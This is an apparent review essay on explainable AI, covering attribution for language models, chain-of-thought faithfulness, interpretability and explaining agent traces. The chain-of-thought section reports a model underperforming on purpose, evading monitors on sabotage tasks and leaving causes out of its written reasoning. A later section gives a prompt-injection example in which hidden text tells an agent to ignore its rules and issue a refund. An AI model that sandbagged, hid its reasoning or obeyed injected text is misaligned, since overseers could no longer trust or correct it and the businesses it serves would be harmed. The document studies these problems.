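- Few of the practitioners in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues mentioned complying with regulations as a purpose.

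The growth of XAI after 2016 overlapped with the GDPR, but that overlap is most of the evidence that the two are connected. The law may matter more from now on, since the ruling in C-203/22 and the postponed duties in the AI Act give companies more specific obligations than they had when the field took shape.

### Researchers as their own audience

The remaining reason concerns who the explanations are for. In 2017, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg warned that explainable AI risked becoming a case of "inmates running the asylum", a phrase the software designer Alan Cooper had used for programmers who design products to suit themselves. They argued that AI researchers were judging explanations by their own sense of what makes a good one, and ignoring decades of research on how people explain things to each other. Of the 23 papers they examined from that year's workshop on explainable AI at the IJCAI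 conference, four referred to relevant work in the social sciences, one built a model on it, and none tested anything with people.

Liao and Varshney likewise report that researchers often developed XAI algorithms primarily to help model developers and other AI researchers inspect their models. This could have led research toward classifiers, because researchers who are their own audience don't need to recruit users such as nurses or loan officers. They can publish a method with only a public dataset, a trained classifier and a plausible-looking picture.

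Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tested part of this argument on a much larger scale. Working with a librarian, they searched the Scopus database for papers and preprints whose titles or abstracts mentioned explainable AI or similar terms, and found 18,254. They then searched this set for terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and read the 253 papers that matched. Of these, 128 had a human evaluation, 109 did not, and 16 were off topic. They divided 128 by 18,254 for their headline figure of 0.7 percent.

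The figure is almost certainly too low. To reach the final stage, a paper had to have a word such as "human" or "user" directly before a word such as "evaluation", "test", "feedback" or "interview" in its title or abstract. The list does not include "study", so a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study" or "participants" would have dropped out. Suh and colleagues did not check a sample of the 18,001 papers they left unread. They argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7 percent, but other counts suggest a larger error. They cite Nauta and colleagues' finding that about one paper in five included an evaluation with users, and Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 11 percent of recent papers claimed a user study. Those samples come from leading conferences, where standards may be higher, so the share for the whole literature could be lower than either. These counts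 suggest that a large majority of papers do not test explanations with people, but nobody has measured the exact share well.

All 253 papers contained terms suggesting that people had been involved, but only a little over half of those on topic had tested their explanations with people. Some researchers argued that their method was explainable by design and needed no test. Others only compared their method's output with human labels. Among the 128 papers with a human evaluation, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some did little more than ask participants whether they found the system explainable.

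DARPA's programme, which did most to make the field prominent, can't be blamed for the neglect of users. Its call required a measure of how well explanations helped users, and Gunning and Aha insist that only experiments with people can provide one.

Suh and colleagues show that many researchers work without an outside audience, but not that this led them to study classifiers. If it had, we would expect researchers explaining other kinds of system to test with people more often. Suh and colleagues cite a review by Wells and Bednarz of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, of which eight (32 percent) included some user testing. That is higher than the one in five that Nauta and colleagues found, but with only 25 papers the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 52 percent. Most of the researchers explaining learned policies rather than classifiers were evidently also working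 without users.

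## Language models and agents under the two senses

Many of the opaque models that people now use are language models, which write text instead of choosing between approval and refusal. They still have a good deal in common with the bank's classifier. A language model produces one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it takes in all the text so far and gives a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 of them. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. For a prompt x and an answer of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, the probability of the whole answer is

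p(y₁, …, y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Each factor on the right is the output of a classifier whose categories are tokens. Walker and Ewetz (2025) point out in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that any attribution method for classifiers can therefore explain a single generated token. Much of the training also resembles supervised learning, because the correct output at each step is the token that came next in the training text.

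Explaining a whole answer is much harder than explaining one token. If the prompt has 2,000 tokens and the answer has 500, attribution produces a million scores linking the prompt to the answer, and another 124,750 linking earlier tokens of the answer to later ones. The scores for each answer token explain only that token, but if Bob asks a chatbot which loan to take, he wants to know why it recommended that loan.

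### Attribution for generated text

Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", and someone asks which words explain "noir". *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) shows that the answer depends on which words may receive a score. If every earlier word is eligible, the scores concentrate on "Le chien est", because those words helped the model predict "noir". If the French words are held fixed and only the prompt is eligible, "black" scores highest.

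The difference matters to anyone looking for the cause of a mistake. When a summary contains an invented fact, the words the model wrote just before it may get the highest scores. These scores measure only what made the next token predictable, but a developer could easily conclude from them that the source document played no part. To find out whether a passage in the document led to the invention, the developer has to keep the summary up to that point fixed and score only the document.

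Nguyen measured how large this effect can be, using 120 factual questions and answers of up to 16 tokens. On average, the model's own earlier tokens received 29 percent of the attribution, the question received 25 percent, and formatting markers received most of the rest. Excluding the model's own tokens from attribution changed nearly half of the five highest-scoring prompt tokens.

The method in these tests, Integrated Gradients, moves from a blank input to the real one in small steps and adds up each token's effect. The contributions should sum to the total change in the score, as Shapley values do. But Nguyen's main test model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and the choice of sub-networks can switch abruptly between steps. With 200 steps, the contributions missed the total by a median of 47 percent, or 17 percent when the choice was held fixed. Attribution can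 still work reasonably well for one token when the sums are wrong. Deleting tokens in order of their scores beat deleting them at random for 91 percent of the tokens tested.

Walker and Ewetz tried to get from single tokens to whole answers. The usual approach adds up the prompt's direct influence on each token and ignores influence that passes through earlier parts of the answer. Suppose the prompt says that Bob owes $12,000 and has repaid $3,000 of it, and asks for a quarter of what remains. The model writes "Bob now owes $9,000", then "A quarter of that is $2,250". The influences might be:

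| | Debt | Repayment | Question | "Bob now owes $9,000" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on "Bob now owes $9,000" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | |
| Direct influence on the final answer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Total influence on the final answer | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | |

Judged by direct influence, the question matters three times as much as the debt. But half of the final answer's influence comes from the intermediate sentence, which itself depends on the debt and the repayment. Passing that share back gives the debt 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.35. If A is the table of all direct influences, the total influences are

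A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and each power of A adds paths with one more intermediate step.

On arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant sentences, this method spread credit over the relevant sentences better than the usual approach in 17 of 20 comparisons. Even in the best case, though, only about 64 percent of the relevant sentences got close to an equal share. This test also assumes that the model used every sentence a person would need. Deletion tests are better evidence of faithfulness, and the new method performed better in all 80 reported for the arithmetic problems and two other datasets, by average margins of 11 to 16 percent. However, it discards negative influences and assumes that influence adds up linearly. Walker and Ewetz present it as an abstraction of how influence spreads through an answer, not as a description of the model's internal computation.

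### The model's own written reasoning

A much simpler approach is to read what the model writes about its own reasoning. Many models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps serve the narrow sense of explainable AI because anyone can read them and they appear to give the reasons for the answer. They can also affect the answer, since they become part of the model's input. But the model may use information that it never writes down.

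Researchers have tested this in three main ways:

- They change the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work on Anthropic's Claude models that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after a mistake, the model was probably not relying on that step.
- They plant a hint, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B and never mentions the note, its reasoning has left out a cause of the answer.
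- They ask contradictory questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the reverse. If the model answers yes to both and argues differently each time, at least one argument is a rationalisation.

Anthropic published its own findings in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reported unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions without planted hints, so artificial prompts are not the only cause. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely. *Lie to Me* cites a similar result for three such models, which were substantially more faithful than models without that training, although the cited study used only hints that invited flattery.

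Faithfulness may not be enough for people supervising a model. *Lie to Me* distinguishes it from monitorability, which depends on whether the text reveals what a supervisor needs to know. Suppose a bank's language model recommends refusing Bob a loan because of his debts and his postcode, but mentions only his debts. Everything it wrote about its reasoning may be true, but a regulator checking the text for discrimination would not learn that the model used his postcode.

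OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

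The overview gives no figure for the fall, but the news site Forkast reports that a related measure, controllability, rose from 16.1 percent in Sol to 60.9 percent in Astra. Controllability measures how well a model can control its own written reasoning. A model that can disguise its reasoning may not do so, so a higher score does not show that the reasoning is unfaithful. OpenAI says its findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. Still, reassuring reasoning is weaker evidence when a model can more easily control what it writes.

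The design of future models could make this worse. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more computation between written tokens. Several safety experts told the magazine that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to watch agents. OpenAI now says the results show the need for ways of auditing models that don't rely on written reasoning.

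### Reading the internal representations

Mechanistic interpretability is the most developed alternative. Researchers analyse a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a text. They identify the concepts those numbers represent, or a circuit, a chain of internal steps that produces a behaviour.

One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, takes a list of activations h and describes it using a few items from a much longer list of features f:

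f = max(0, W h + b), h′ = V f + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

‖h − h′‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises information lost when the tool rebuilds the activations as h′, and the second pushes most features to zero. Researchers then collect the texts on which a feature is active and give the feature a label, such as "debt". The label is their interpretation, and h′ never matches h exactly, so the description can be wrong or incomplete.

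Interventions provide a better test. A model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas might represent Texas internally before it answers Austin. If researchers replace that representation with the one for California and the answer changes to Sacramento, they have good evidence that the model used the intermediate step. *J-Space* (2026), a sceptical article about claims to read models' minds, notes that Anthropic had already traced hidden multi-step reasoning and the planning of rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

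*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper that Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues published in July 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The name comes from the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the lens measures how an activation affects the model's eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts, to find concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize". Gurnee and colleagues argue that these concepts work like the global workspace that some neuroscientists propose for the brain, a small set of contents available for report and deliberate reasoning, while most processing is not available for either.

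Such a lens could help explain models because it might show the bank that "postcode" was active even though the written reasoning mentioned only debts. It would not prove that the postcode caused the refusal, because the lens averages effects over many contexts and this was one decision. It would also miss anything the model used but could not put into words. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion with one of the paper's authors, during which the paper changed partly in response to their queries. This outside criticism is useful, but it is not an independent replication.

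### Part of explainable AI or a separate science

Researchers in explainable AI often count mechanistic interpretability as part of their field. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) lists circuits and sparse autoencoders as explainability methods alongside LIME and SHAP, and Walker and Ewetz include mechanistic interpretability among strategies for explaining language models. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that it was the main subject of about a fifth of recent explainability papers. It also fits Liao and Varshney's narrow scope, which includes model internals.

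The argument for treating this research as a separate field is that its aims and audience are different. Researchers can study a model's representation of concepts out of scientific curiosity, as biologists study a cell, and their account can succeed even if only specialists understand it. Anthropic called its earlier work *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, and the commentary by Dehaene and Naccache concerns consciousness, not whether anyone can use the findings to judge an answer. DARPA's focus on end users would exclude most of this research.

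The two fields have different aims, but their methods and subject overlap too much for a clean division. LIME's early users were often developers too, and LIME is still considered explainable AI. Developers and auditors who need to know whether a model is hiding something are also an audience, and OpenAI's call for new auditing methods suggests that this audience is growing. Mechanistic interpretability is therefore better described as belonging to the narrow sense by subject but seldom producing explanations for people like Bob.

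### Explaining what an agent did

A language model becomes an agent when software lets it use tools, such as a search engine or a booking system, over many steps. Its behaviour then resembles the delivery robot's more than the loan classifier's, because each action changes the input it receives next. Chaduvula and colleagues argue that an explanation must then cover a trajectory, the whole sequence of states, actions and observations, rather than a prediction.

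They tested this on 50 airline customer-service tasks, such as rebooking a flight. A language model checked the log of each run for six kinds of fault, without being told whether the run had succeeded. The clearest sign of failure was losing track of the current state, such as by working from an out-of-date booking. This fault appeared in 53 percent of failed runs and 19 percent of successful ones. Runs with the fault succeeded 37.5 percent of the time, compared with 73.5 percent for the others.

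These results are suggestive at best. With six faults and only 50 runs, one large difference could easily arise by chance. The paper's figures are also inconsistent: it reports 28 successes, but the rates for individual faults imply 31. On a second benchmark, wrong tool choices appeared only in failed runs, but just two runs succeeded.

Chaduvula and colleagues also conclude that attribution cannot reliably diagnose such failures. They trained a simple model to predict success from the six faults and applied SHAP to it. SHAP ranked the faults sensibly across all runs but did not show where a particular run went wrong. No method could have recovered that detail from the simple model, because its only inputs were six yes-or-no labels, with no sequence of events. Chaduvula and colleagues did not apply attribution to the agent's own choices. Their argument that attribution would need to cover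 the available alternatives and the agent's current state is more convincing than the experiment.

Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, aimed at explanations for end users. Suppose Bob asks an agent to find the cheapest loan from a lender that accepts self-employed borrowers. Their program works through the log in four stages:

1. Split the request into requirements that can be checked separately. Here the loan must be the cheapest, and the lender must accept self-employed people.
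2. At each step, judge from the agent's next action whether it treats a requirement as settled.
3. Look for evidence that the requirement is settled, recording separately what the agent wrote and what its tools returned. Every judgement must point to a place in the log.
4. Compare the two, and write an explanation using only the resulting report.

If the agent recommends a lender after comparing interest rates but never checks who may apply, the program labels the second requirement "ungrounded", so Bob learns that he should check before applying. If a search result had confirmed that the lender accepts self-employed people and the agent had kept looking anyway, the label would have been "missed external evidence".

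Vineis and colleagues ran the program on 548 logs of agents answering questions. For 32 of them, a person independently filled in the same kind of report, and the program's version matched 81.6 percent of the entries on average. When a language model filled in the report directly, it matched 6.1 percent. A single mistake made an entry count as wrong, but this strict scoring can't explain so large a gap. When the language model instead wrote explanations straight from the logs, human raters judged 46 percent of the explanations unfaithful to the logs.

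In the same study, a language model rated 83 percent of the explanations written straight from the log positively overall, while people rated only 22 percent positively. This is a reason to be cautious about using language models as judges, as Chaduvula and colleagues did. The two studies asked their judges for different things, so the airline results may still be right, but somebody should check them by hand.

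Explanations of this kind are faithful to the log, which is weaker than being faithful to the model. The log may show that the agent never checked who could apply, but not why the model skipped that step. Vineis and colleagues acknowledge that their method also can't explain anything the log leaves out. They designed the explanations for end users, but the raters judged accuracy and quality, and nobody tested whether the explanations helped people like Bob make better decisions.

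### Replaying a step

A log shows the order of events but not which of them caused the outcome. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Blaming the step that issued the refund would be a mistake, because the decision came one step earlier. Language models are poor at finding such steps from logs alone. The paper reports a best accuracy of about 14 percent on the Who&When benchmark.

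The proposed solution is to change a step and see whether the outcome changes. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes one version, in which a program keeps everything before the suspect step, has a language model suggest several small corrections to that step, and reruns all the later steps. The step counts as responsible if at least one correction turns failure into success.

This closely resembles the way Fox and colleagues compare a plan with the user's alternative, which Sarwar calls a contrastive plan. Both approaches answer a question about one step by comparing two complete sequences. Chaduvula and colleagues similarly want counterfactuals for agents to cover alternative plans and tool calls as well as altered inputs.

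However, the comparison proves less for an agent than for a planner. An optimal planner finds the best way to complete the alternative, so it shows exactly how the two plans compare. A language model's choices usually involve chance, so a failed run might have succeeded on a second attempt with nothing changed. To rule this out, researchers would also need to rerun the original step several times. In *CausalFlow*, the model that suggests corrections also receives feedback on the failure, so a correction might succeed by supplying the answer rather than by repairing the faulty step. Replay also needs a safe copy of the agent's surroundings so that, for example, testing a bank's agent doesn't issue real refunds.

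### What developers disclose

None of these methods provides the information about data, performance and limits that the broad sense also includes. For large models, that information has to come mainly from the developer. Developers of the best-known models usually provide it in a system card, which is similar to a model card but longer and also covers safety tests and safeguards.

OpenAI's overview of Astra shows what such disclosure does well. It states that Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step, which makes it OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged about half as often as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. It also discloses the decline in monitorability, even though doing so is not in the company's commercial interest.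 A bank deciding whether to let Astra act for its customers would find all of this useful.

The overview says much less about data. It says that changes to the composition of the training data helped make Astra better aligned, but not what the data contains or where OpenAI got it. Bob's bank could publish a datasheet for its past loans, but it could not write one for a language model it had bought unless the supplier provided this information.

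That gap is common across the industry. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a yearly assessment led from Stanford, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Some of that fall may reflect changes in the index, which added indicators and covered companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But there were real lapses too. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google was late with its model card for Gemini 2.5.

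According to the institute, the whole industry is opaque about training data, the computing power used for training, how people use the models, and the effects of that use. Stanford CRFM, the research centre that publishes the index, adds that companies have scored poorly on data in every edition. IBM's score shows that a developer of large models can disclose far more than most do, so model size alone does not excuse the lack of disclosure. Developers may have commercial or legal reasons for saying little about their data, and advances in attribution or interpretability would not remove those reasons.
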